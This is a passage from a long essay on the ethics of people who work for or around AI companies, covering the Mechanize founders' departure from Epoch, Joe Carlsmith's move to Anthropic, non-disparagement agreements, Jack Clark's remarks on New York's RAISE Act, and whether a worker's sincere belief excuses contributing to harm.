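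Still, people's surprise was understandable. Epoch had raised money on the forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. One critic admitted that he had always thought Epoch aimed to reduce existential risk, and had only just learned that it had explicitly said otherwise.

Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He said the company was new and separately funded, and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, nothing in the grant that had paid for his work at Epoch was about slowing AI. He thought it absurd that an employee should owe permanent loyalty to the opinions of people who had once funded his employer.

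His accuser then corrected the accusation, writing that the funders had wanted to understand trends in AI capabilities in order to make AI safer. This makes the charge much weaker, because Epoch did produce research on those trends.

A temporary obligation would be enough for the critics' argument, however. Another commenter imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental group, learns her trade at its expense, and then goes straight to a timber company for far more money. He would call her a sellout. He pointed out that governments often restrict what officials may do for a limited time after they leave, partly because even the appearance of impropriety does damage. He probably wouldn't blame Barnett, though. The lawyer's case is worse in at least one way, since by joining the group she gave people reason to think she shared its cause, and a forecaster needn't share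 any cause to do his job.

Chris Leong argued that a forecasting institute needs staff who disagree about AI risk, or its forecasts will be biased, and that it needs outsiders to speak freely to its staff. Both become harder, he said, if staff may leave to make money from speeding up AI. He also thought that Barnett's word "meaningful" left a lot of room for interpretation.

The damage Leong describes seems real, but it is hard to write a rule against causing it. If nobody may use what they learned from an organisation against its interests, then people who left OpenAI over safety and later criticised it also broke the rule. A narrower rule about confidential information would be fairer, but nobody showed that the founders had misused any.

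It is also unclear how far money influenced them. Their website put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large". In *casebash's shortform*, Leong, who posts as casebash, suspected that they didn't wait mainly because they would miss the chance to cash in on the AI boom. That could well explain the timing, but it explains their opinions less well, since they had expressed doubts about AI risk before there was a company to promote, and Barnett and colleagues were still arguing against their critics that November. Leong later called the company even more irresponsible for starting with software engineering. Someone replied on the same page that a "software singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself by writing better software, was unlikely. Checking whether anybody has been consistent can't settle that disagreement, because it is about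 AI.

The charge of contradicting a stated principle therefore fails against Barnett and, on the evidence the critics produced, against Erdil. Besiroglu is more open to the charge because he was Epoch's associate director from the start and so had more influence over how it presented itself to donors and recruits. If he knew they supported Epoch because they thought he shared their fears, he should have corrected them, but nobody established that he knew.

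The founders of Mechanize could hardly have returned the skills and reputations they gained at Epoch, but an organisation can return unspent money. One commenter noted that Epoch's fundraising in February 2023 was meant to cover the period up to September 2025. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, says he became more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. The commenter asked whether an organisation that changes its views should offer to return unspent donations, as a progressive campaign group perhaps should if it turns moderate, but accepted that the shift at Epoch was smaller and that donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Any such debt would be Epoch's, and the founders of Mechanize would owe it only so far as they had helped to mislead the donors.

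### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, had said a great deal about AI risk and did not claim to have changed his mind. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power and deceive the people who train them. In November 2025, he left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

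In his statement about the move, Carlsmith put the probability that the technology destroys "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. He added that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face that fact directly. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He had become more pessimistic after spending much of a year working out the most promising plan he could. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might do it anyway.

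He said that taking the job conveyed some approval of Anthropic, since he felt more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors, but that he did not endorse everything the company had done or said. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. He would not feel obliged to defend the company or to speak up every time he disagreed with it.

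He had also negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic would have to approve writing about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear he was speaking for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated about what he planned to write on AI. If he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He would also leave if he came to think taking the job was a mistake, though he thought he was more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

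Carlsmith said he would try to live so that he could comfortably afford to quit, or to see his Anthropic equity lose its value. A reader on LessWrong asked why somebody with influence over safety decisions should accept equity at all. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he planned to accept the equity for now and reconsider later. His reasons included the good that donations could do, which is often the only reason people in his position mention, as well as his own security and freedom and the chance to help his family.

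The harshest reaction came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who found it incredible that Carlsmith's post could read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic and yet reach the opposite conclusion. He thought Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots" to justify something he knew, deep down, to be unconscionable. Another reader replied that Carlsmith probably just disagreed about the relative strength of the objections and the answers. The critic still complained that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing Anthropic and working for an international treaty to restrain all the companies.

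That complaint is partly unfair. Carlsmith discusses such restraint at length, supports it, and argues that people inside a company can sometimes promote it, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger. But he explicitly declines to explain how he compared the job with his alternatives. The critic is right that this comparison matters a great deal, and readers can't check it.

His published principles mostly concern what companies should be allowed to do. Someone can believe that no company should be allowed to build superintelligence and still think that, while companies are building it, careful people should work on the designs. Similarly, someone can want nuclear weapons abolished and still work on the locks that prevent their accidental use. He would have contradicted himself if he had told other people not to take such jobs, but neither he nor his critic cites any such advice.

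His readers had relied on him as an independent analyst, and he told them about the change before he started the job. The reputation he brings from his old position is a less clear case, because it probably makes Anthropic look more trustworthy, whatever disclaimers he attaches. He recognised this problem and wrote the statement partly to limit it.

He had learned nothing that made the danger look smaller to him. His incentives had changed, because he now had a job offer, with equity, for work he thought suited him unusually well. He therefore can't defend himself by saying that he honestly changed his mind. He has to argue that his principles allowed the job all along, and much of that argument depends on whether one may work for an employer that does more harm than good.

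The length of his list of objections is poor evidence for the charge of rationalisation, because people who have thought hard about a difficult decision also produce long lists. But his candour doesn't refute the charge, since people can rationalise in public and in great detail. His later conduct would be better evidence, though the statement is rather vague about how to judge it. He wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race by itself, but the statement doesn't specify what conditions would make that right, which readers asked about. His commitment about public writing is easier to check.

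### Does the rule punish people for having principles?

Suppose two engineers take the same job at the same company. One has said publicly that the technology might kill everyone, and the other has never expressed an opinion. Only the first can be accused of contradicting himself. If that accusation is serious, ambitious people will learn not to state their principles.

In a related argument, the short personal note *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* claims that punishing people who hold true beliefs but act inconsistently with them pressures them to return to false beliefs. Its author argues that becoming consistent can take time, and that a person may need to acquire true beliefs before gradually adopting the right actions. He used to criticise Dario Amodei for building superintelligence while putting the chance of human extinction from AI at around 25%, a figure the author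 gave from memory. He still thinks that what Amodei is doing is "not good", but he is glad that Amodei is open about the belief.

People who are frank about their motives can attract criticism that less open people avoid. A forum critic who listed reasons to distrust AI safety organisations felt bad about including Epoch, because its director had opened himself to criticism by being unusually frank about his motives. The critic guessed that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three were only pretending to care about existential risk, but he couldn't list them because he didn't know which they were.

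The objection works well against a rule that forbids any conflict between a person's past words and present job. It is much weaker against a rule based on the five questions, because someone who has stated a principle can still satisfy that rule by explaining the change openly and not exploiting people's reliance on his old view. Some experimental evidence also suggests that openness reduces blame. In 2017, the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people judged hypocrites harshly because condemning a wrong falsely suggests that one doesn't commit it. Participants did not think badly of fictional characters who condemned something and admitted to doing it themselves. People may be less forgiving when the admitted conduct could contribute to human extinction.

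Stating a principle can also benefit the person who states it. It can bring him donations, recruits and the trust of worried colleagues, because others expect him to act on it. If they could not complain when he didn't, they would have little reason to trust him in the first place. The engineer who said nothing gets none of these benefits, so it is fair that he doesn't face the same complaint.

But he should not be judged more favorably overall than his outspoken colleague. He does the same work, with the same effects, so whatever is wrong with the work itself is equally wrong for both. Critics of AI companies can easily overlook this, because they can show a contradiction by quoting a person's old posts, whereas showing that the work is harmful requires an argument about AI.

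## Insincere public statements and agreed silence

Insincerity is harder to prove than inconsistency, because it depends on what the speaker believed at the time. The cowardly statements that Drake Thomas condemned range from outright lies to remarks that are true but misleading. Some people say nothing because they have signed an agreement not to speak.

### Lies, misleading truths, omissions and indifference

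On the usual definition, a person lies if he says something he believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it.

In an invented example, a company's new model gave testers usable help with a chemical weapon in 3 of 50 attempts, and the head of communications has read the results. If she tells a reporter that the model refused every time, she is lying. She could truthfully say that it refused in dozens of tests, since it refused 47 times, but the reporter would conclude that it always refused. If she wants him to conclude this, she is misleading him.

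Leaving something out deceives people only if they expect to be told it. Nobody expects a press release to contain everything a company knows, but a changelog is supposed to list what has changed. Mikhail Samin alleges that Anthropic dropped its commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause without announcing this or mentioning it in the policy's changelog. If he is right, readers who relied on the changelog ended up with a false belief, even if every entry in it was accurate. The omission may not have been deliberate, because people summarising a long rewrite can miss things.

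Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a further kind of insincerity. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth so that he can hide it. Suppose a copywriter at the invented company calls the model the safest ever built because the page needs a strong opening line, and never asks whether anyone has compared it with other models. Even if the claim is true, he misrepresents himself, because readers assume he had a reason to believe it.

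### Is misleading any better than lying?

Many deontologists think lying is worse than keeping quiet. One reason is that a person can always obey a strict rule against lying by saying nothing, whereas nobody could obey a strict duty to tell everyone everything they might want to know. Another is that a speaker who asserts something asks her listener to take her word for it, so if she lies, she abuses trust she has just invited. If she stays silent, she usually leaves him no worse informed than before.

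Some philosophers extend this leniency to misleading statements, because the listener draws the false conclusion himself and so shares responsibility for it. The reporter could have asked whether the model had ever failed to refuse.

Jennifer Saul rejects this defence in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who is severely allergic to peanuts, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. Frieda asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully says no. Saul thinks it absurd to suppose that George has behaved even slightly better than if he had lied. She makes an exception for settings such as courtrooms, where the opposing lawyer's job is to ask the next question.

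Saul's view seems right for most company statements. The argument that the listener shares the blame works best when he can check what he hears, but the reporter can't see the test results. A company also has time to choose its words, often with a lawyer's help, so it deserves little credit for deceiving people with a true statement instead of a false one. The distinction still matters to critics, because to show that a true statement was deceptive, they have to show that the speaker meant it to mislead.

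### How a company can lie when none of its staff do

In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey argues that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive. A company can make a statement through anyone it has authorised to speak for it. Its beliefs depend on its operative members, the people whose judgement determines what it does. Roughly, the company believes something if a significant share of them believe it on grounds that fit together reasonably well.

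Other philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept as its position. Lackey objects that this would make it far too easy for companies to avoid lying. Her example is a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but agree, for financial reasons, to adopt the position that it is safe. If that position were the company's belief, its advertisements saying so would be sincere.

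A company might lie without any employee lying. Suppose the invented company's first round of tests finds no problems, and a press officer writes a launch page that says so. A second round finds the 3 failures in 50, and the chief executive, the head of testing and the head of product all read the report. They notice that the old page is due to go out the next morning, and each decides to let it, hoping customers will believe it. The press officer, who hasn't heard about the second round, publishes the page in good faith.

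The press officer has not lied, because she believes what she wrote, and the executives have not lied, because they haven't asserted anything. But on Lackey's account the company has lied, because it stated through its authorised spokeswoman something that the executives believe to be false, and they intend the statement to deceive. If a junior tester had been the only person to see the second set of results and had forgotten to send them on, the company would not have lied, though it might have been negligent.

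Staff have different responsibilities. Someone who drafts a sentence he knows to be false is not excused because someone else will sign it. The press officer did nothing wrong by publishing a page she had good reason to believe, but once she learns about the second round she must stop repeating the claim and ask for a correction. The head of testing has a stronger duty to correct it, because readers are relying on her department's work. An engineer on another project who hears a rumour need only pass his concern to someone who can check. If their superiors refuse to correct the page, whether any of them may go outside the company is a question about whistleblowing.

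### Should people who fear AI say so plainly?

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

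Soares thinks that many people who privately fear extinction talk about smaller dangers because these seem more acceptable, and that this is a serious mistake. Listeners are often more willing to hear the real fear than the speaker expects. Talking about other dangers takes up the meeting's time, confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, and makes them suspicious.

Soares illustrates the last point with SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance later treated AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness or a gift to established companies. This doesn't surprise Soares, who argues that people who believed everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. A friend who helped write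 the bill instead concluded from the governor's veto that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares accepts that the evidence fits both views.

His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who had praised the book privately were not yet willing to do so publicly. This shows that some serious people will listen to a plain statement of the danger, but not that they will act on it.

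Whether plain speaking works is a separate question from whether softening is honest. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares gives the example of telling people that AI deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. The speaker hasn't said that the chance is small, but his listener will reasonably assume he thinks so, since people who believe a danger is large don't usually argue for attention in this way. If the speaker chose the wording to hide how worried he was, he has misled her in Saul's sense.

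Soares's test is whether a speaker has said plainly what the main problem is and how bad he thinks it is. People who work at AI companies can pass it. In one of Soares's examples of a courageous statement, the speaker says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that he is trying to build it anyway because he thinks he will do it better than the next person. Soares thinks the conduct is perhaps a bit cowardly but the statement is not. Joe Carlsmith's account of why he was joining Anthropic also passes the test.

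Soares agrees that people can be tactful without being insincere. He objects to the content of what they say rather than their tone, and he is happy for someone to tell a senator that the two of them needn't agree about extinction to work together on other things. One commenter added that speakers should not treat a claim as obvious when their audience finds it contentious.

Uncertainty makes it harder to speak plainly. Another commenter, taking the perspective of someone who puts the risk at about 25%, said he could not honestly call AI development ridiculous and say it should stop, because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared doing so to Iranian leftists confidently calling for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that people with this view often tell outsiders only that they prefer to continue with safeguards, without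 mentioning that they would want to stop if it could be done well. The commenter admitted that he had sometimes made this mistake.

Speakers can also withhold confidential information honestly if they admit they are doing so. Soares says he isn't free to share all the details of his dinners with officials, so readers can give his evidence less weight. An employee who answers "I can't discuss that" isn't deceiving anyone either.

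Choosing what to emphasise seems honest as long as the speaker would answer truthfully if asked how worried they were. A researcher invited to a meeting about biological weapons can talk about them for an hour without mentioning extinction. But if a legislator asks the researcher what she fears most about AI, and she names bioterrorism while privately fearing extinction more, she has lied. Between these cases, much depends on the speaker's role. Someone who advises legislators on the dangers of AI owes them a fuller picture than an engineer owes the people he meets at a party. The engineer may be cowardly if he changes the subject, but he is not necessarily being deceitful.

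### Agreements not to criticise

Most companies require their staff to keep trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids a person to criticise the company even if the criticism is true and uses only public information. Some also forbid the person to reveal that they have signed.

This last clause is the most troubling, because people treat the silence of former employees as evidence. Suppose ten researchers leave a company, six of them think it is reckless, and five of those six have signed secret agreements. Outsiders hear one complaint and conclude that the other nine researchers were satisfied. If the agreements were public, outsiders would know that they could infer very little from the silence. A secret agreement can therefore deceive the public even if nobody says anything false.

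In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company and had forbidden them to acknowledge that the ban existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity.

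Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published details of company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read or remembered the clause. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where these were mutual. It also dropped the clause from its standard departure papers.

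The exception for mutual agreements may apply to Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked the companies' safety practices, reported that they and OpenAI seemed to have agreed not to disparage each other, though neither side has published the terms. If they did, the release didn't cover them.

Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement clauses of its own in some severance agreements. It first addressed them publicly in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka revealed them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had recently been removing them. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to reveal it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also expressed regret that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

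Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen very clearly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his was explicit and said that Anthropic had since released him from it. Their evidence shows that at least some agreements were clear. But McCandlish wrote only that some were unclear, which could be true if the wording varied. In that case, his remark was misleading rather than false, since readers would naturally conclude that the secrecy was a drafting accident. He may also not have looked at the agreements closely. Either way, the company had the contracts and could have checked them before he described them.

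Anthropic added the new rule to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to forbid anyone from disclosing such a clause. This still allows clauses against other kinds of criticism, but no longer secret ones. Anthropic can revise this promise, as it can the rest of the policy.

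The law gives more limited protection. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, includes whistleblower protections for employees of AI developers. These mainly protect people who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. A former employee who wants to tell the public that his old company is careless still depends largely on what he signed and whether the company enforces it.

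### What Jack Clark said about the RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill that would require the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it in posts on X, while saying the company had not yet taken an official position. He wrote that it appeared "multi-million dollar fines could be imposed for minor, technical violations", and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies".

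That November, Samin accused Clark of lying. He argued that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing power, so it could not affect smaller companies, and that Clark would have known this.

The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) mostly supports Samin on the bill's scope. To count as a "large developer", a company had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. The definition of a frontier model also included some cheaper models, made by using a larger model to train a smaller one at a cost of more than $5 million. A start-up might well spend that much, but the $100 million threshold would still exclude it.

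The one exception was a small company that acquired all of a developer's rights in a frontier model. It would have had to comply, because the recipient of such a transfer became the large developer, whatever its size. Such transfers would probably be rare, and nothing suggests that Clark had them in mind.

Clark had a better case on the fines. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the bill set no minimum. It also gave companies no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before facing a penalty, which was another of Clark's complaints, according to Dazed. A fine of several million dollars for a trivial mistake was therefore conceivable, but it would have gone against the bill's requirement that the amount depend on how severe the violation was.

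Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told reporters that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Another defender publicly told Clark that lobbyists were already presenting the bill as a burden on start-ups and that Clark was helping to spread this falsehood.

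Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiations that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes an amendment that also replaced the spending threshold with one of $500 million in annual revenue. The smaller fines may suggest that others agreed with Clark that the original ones were excessive. His remark about smaller companies described the earlier bill, so neither change makes it more accurate.

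Clark's remark was a lie only if he believed that the bill posed no real risk to smaller companies and wanted readers to think that it did. He probably knew about the threshold, because he worked on AI policy and the bill was only five pages long. But he may have meant companies smaller than Google or OpenAI that still spend over $100 million on training. If he realised that readers would think of start-ups instead, he misled them with words that were true in the sense he privately meant. He may also have repeated a common complaint about regulation without checking whether it applied to this bill, which would be closer to Frankfurt's indifference to truth. Or he may have made a mistake. The public evidence isn't enough to establish which of these happened, or whether he lied, but it does show that the remark gave a misleading picture of the bill.

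Neither Clark nor Anthropic appears to have answered the accusation directly. One Anthropic employee disputed much of Samin's wider criticism of the company but did not discuss this remark. Clark had argued earlier that autumn, in a different dispute, for simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups, so he already understood what such a threshold does.

After Gounardes replied, Clark could easily have corrected the remark or explained which companies he meant, but he does not appear to have done either. That silence is harder to excuse than a careless post. Even if Clark had only made a mistake, any colleague who had read the bill's definitions and still repeated the remark to a legislator would have misled that legislator.

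## Workers who do not believe their work is harmful

A speaker who makes a sincere mistake has not lied, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. Drake Thomas's defence of the ordinary AI employee treats helping to cause harm in the same way. If an engineer thinks talk of extinction is nonsense and joins an AI company for the salary and the interesting problems, she may be mistaken, but on this view she has not broken a moral rule. Written out, the argument is:

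1. A constraint against helping to cause harm applies only to people who believe they are helping to cause it, or who intend to.
2. Many people who work at AI companies do not believe that their work causes the harm critics see in it.
3. So these people do not break the constraint by choosing their jobs.

The conclusion is narrow. Someone could accept it and still think that the work is disastrous and that everyone doing it should quit tomorrow.

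The evidence for the second premise is mostly anecdotal, but people who fit it are easy to find. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, are an obvious example. Samin says that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think having the company at the frontier is net-positive. They fit the premise less well than Mechanize's founders do, because a person who thinks her work does more good than harm still believes it does some harm, and she needs an argument that the good can justify it. The belief argument works best for people who deny that their work does any harm.

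### Is a rule that ignores beliefs consequentialism in disguise?

In May 2026, the forum writer TFD defended the first premise in *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*. The post responds to Scott Alexander's essay *What Deontological Bars?*, which describes a dispute among people worried about AI. Some who campaign for a pause suspect that a deontological bar forbids supporting AI companies, and some who work with the companies suspect that one forbids certain kinds of mass activism.

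TFD points out that nobody would see a bar against supporting a company that used AI to help puppies. People object to supporting a frontier company because they think it has a reasonable chance of causing something like human extinction. The supposed bar therefore depends on a belief about the company, and TFD thinks the belief must be held by the person taking the job. If the bar depended instead on how dangerous the company actually is, it would be "consequentialism in disguise". TFD advises critics who think a worker's beliefs are false to say so, instead of accusing the worker of violating a bar that applies only to people who share the critics' beliefs.

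One commenter replied that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short, and that a version full of exceptions that depend on people's reasons could not coordinate a community. TFD answered that hardly anyone takes the commandment literally. People drive cars knowing they might kill someone, and don't think they are breaking it. They understand it as a ban on murder, which requires intent.

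Another commenter raised the harder problem that rules are supposed to override people's own calculations, so they have to bind even people who think the rule gives the wrong answer. Alexander's essay explains why with the example of assassination: far more people think they can predict when killing a bad leader would turn out well than actually can. A rule against assassination protects a country only if everyone obeys it, including the few who can predict this correctly.

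TFD can accept this, because the assassin knows that he is killing someone, although he is confident that it will do good. A hunter who shoots a man he takes for a deer doesn't know that he is killing a person. A constraint can allow for the hunter's ignorance of what he is doing without allowing for the assassin's confidence about the results.

It is unclear whether a sceptical AI engineer is more like the hunter or the assassin. If the rule forbids helping to build something that could kill everyone, and she thinks what she is building couldn't, she is like the hunter. If the rule forbids trying to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, she may know that she is doing this, and her optimism about the outcome is like the assassin's. So the belief defence depends heavily on how critics word the rule, and they would also have to show that such a rule exists.

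TFD's phrase about disguise also overstates the case. Consequentialists think that good enough results justify an act, but they disagree about whose beliefs matter, and some judge people by the results they expected. Ruth's promise to help her neighbour binds her even if she is convinced he'll manage without her, yet nobody would call that a consequentialist rule. TFD also omits a third possibility, that a bar might depend on what the worker's evidence supports.

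Deontologists needn't ignore beliefs. Seth Lazar's *Duty And Doubt* sets out a simple deontological credo on which "our reasons, intentions and beliefs can likewise matter" to whether an act is permissible. But the first premise is much stronger, since it makes belief or intention necessary for breaking the constraint.

### The doctor and the drug

Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" in *On What Matters*, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* quotes his definitions. They all start from what is wrong in the ordinary sense, meaning roughly what one mustn't do:

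- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true.
- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

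Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that she thinks is safe, and he dies because he is allergic to it. She has acted wrongly in the fact-relative sense but not in the belief-relative sense. Whether she has acted wrongly in the evidence-relative sense depends on why she thought the drug was safe. If the laboratory had mixed up his test results, her evidence supported giving it. If the allergy was on the second page of his notes and she read only the first, her evidence did not support giving the drug, even though she was just as sincere in thinking it safe.

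The first premise implies the same verdict in both versions, because the doctor doesn't believe she is doing harm in either. That is the right result if the charge is murder. But a doctor also has a duty not to give drugs without checking that they are safe, and she violates it when she skips the second page. This duty would protect patients poorly if doctors could satisfy it by not reading the patients' notes. So the first premise is plausible for a constraint against intentional killing but false for a constraint against endangering people, because whether someone violates the second constraint depends at least partly on the evidence.

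Parfit thought that people who don't separate these senses "may needlessly disagree", and this seems to have happened in the argument about AI workers. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thought people at the big AI companies were most likely committing a great atrocity but did not want to call them evil. His claim about the atrocity concerns the facts as he sees them, while Thomas's claim about job titles concerns what the workers believe, so they could both be correct. The Philosophers' Magazine doubts that "wrong" really has so many senses, but also finds problems with the alternatives. However one describes the difference, the doctor who didn't read the notes deserves a criticism that the doctor misled by the laboratory's mistake does not.

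It is harder to say what the evidence supports about AI than about an allergy, because informed people disagree about the same arguments. The published arguments probably don't give everyone decisive reasons to believe that AI will kill us all, but the critics' case doesn't require decisive reasons. The doctor would also act wrongly if the notes said that the patient might be allergic and she gave him the drug without testing him. Another commenter observed that when some people see danger and others see none, most listeners reasonably conclude that there could be some danger. A worker who is certain that there is none needs a better reason than disagreement among experts.

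Some workers may accept the danger but disagree about what matters. Oliver Habryka, who thinks it unreasonable to ignore future people, argued that someone who cared only about people now alive might accept even a 50% chance of extinction if advanced AI could prevent those people's deaths and give them more than about 35 extra years of life. Rough estimates from ChatGPT suggested that about half of them would otherwise die within 30 years and about three-quarters within 40. Another commenter replied that even on this view it would probably make sense to wait about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI.

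A worker who reasons like this can't say that she doesn't believe in the harm, so her defence would have to rest on her moral beliefs. A sincere conviction that future people don't matter hardly makes it permissible to endanger them, even though Parfit added a fourth sense of "wrong", in which an act is wrong if and only if the agent believes it is.

### Objections from the original discussion

A reader replied to Thomas that not knowing the consequences of one's actions doesn't always remove responsibility for them. In the reader's first example, someone works hard to elect a politician she believes is principled. Once in office, he turns out to be a cowardly sellout, and thousands die. The reader thought she would bear some responsibility for the outcome and for repairing the damage.

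The campaigner would probably owe something, but people can owe help without having done wrong. A driver who hits a child through no fault of his own should do more for the family than a passer-by should, but he wasn't wrong to drive. The campaigner is like the driver if she looked into the candidate's record and found nothing. If she ignored several credible accusations of corruption, she is more like the doctor who didn't turn the page.

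A duty to repair harm afterwards is of little use if the harm is extinction, because nobody will be left to help. An AI worker who accepts such a duty therefore has to look for signs that she was wrong while there is still time to act on them.

The reader's second example was an employee who works hard for a company and then discovers that it has been stealing its customers' money. She may owe the customers help even if she is innocent, partly because some of their money went into her wages. How innocent she is depends on what she could see. A receptionist may have seen no sign of the theft, but an accountant who kept finding invoices for customers who didn't exist should have asked questions. An AI engineer has less excuse than the receptionist in one respect, because the danger is public knowledge. Dario Amodei, for example, has written about it at length.

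The reader also listed legal examples supplied by a language model. A company can be liable for harm from its product even if it followed every safety procedure, an employer can be liable for what its staff do at work, and a seller can be liable for a false statement made in good faith. The reader admitted these were a bit different. The law often makes someone pay because they are best placed to prevent the harm or bear the cost, which doesn't imply they behaved badly. The reader still thought that anyone who works for a company that builds a doomsday machine bears some responsibility, even if they didn't know.

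Thomas largely conceded the point. He apologised for having been sloppy and agreed that it was very reasonable to accuse people at the major AI companies of "something like negligence / willful ignorance". He thought this could be a serious failing, and plausibly the main moral one for many of them. He still objected to calling people evil when their employer's work turns out badly, as if they had intended that outcome.

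This is a large concession. If many workers don't believe their work is harmful because of their own negligence, their disbelief may clear them of knowingly doing harm, but not of carelessly endangering people.

Another critic, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, attacked Thomas's remark that working at an AI company requires less of a failure of character than working at a tobacco company. Miller wrote that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and that superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. He thought AI workers felt morally superior mainly because the public had spent decades stigmatising tobacco but had not yet stigmatised AI.

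Thomas agreed that a typical AI job has worse expected consequences than a tobacco job, and that someone who shared Miller's beliefs would show worse character by taking one. But he didn't think it made sense to apply these figures to people who reject the beliefs behind them. He compared them to people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, whom he didn't consider unusually evil.

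He is right that we can't tell what a worker believes from the number of possible deaths. But both comparisons show that an excuse can weaken over time. Someone who promoted communism in 1890 could not have known about the famines of the 1930s, but someone who dismissed reports of them in 1935 had much less excuse. Likewise, a cigarette salesman could more easily be innocent in 1930 than in 1970. In each case, the later person might have been just as sincere as the earlier one, but he had worse evidence for his belief.

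Another commenter suggested comparing AI workers with Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and insisted it was safe, even when shown evidence to the contrary and after suffering from lead poisoning himself. The comparison is unfair to most AI workers, since no AI has yet caused extinction and the evidence that one could consists largely of arguments and of how present systems behave. But it does show why sincerity isn't enough, because even if Midgley believed everything he said, he wasn't justified in believing it given the evidence he had.

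Miller's last objection was that AI workers can't plead ignorance, because they are smart, most have already heard the arguments, and the heads of their own companies acknowledge the risk. Thomas agreed that many had heard arguments that might have convinced them if they had reasoned better and spent more time on them. He called the failure to consider such arguments seriously "a stain on someone's character", but thought most people would fail in the same way.

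The earlier critic replied that most people don't fail in this way, because they don't work at AI companies or have nearly as much power over others, and that people who seek out such power have a duty to use it well. This seems right. Most people would also be careless about sterilising instruments if they had never had to do it, but that doesn't excuse a surgeon.

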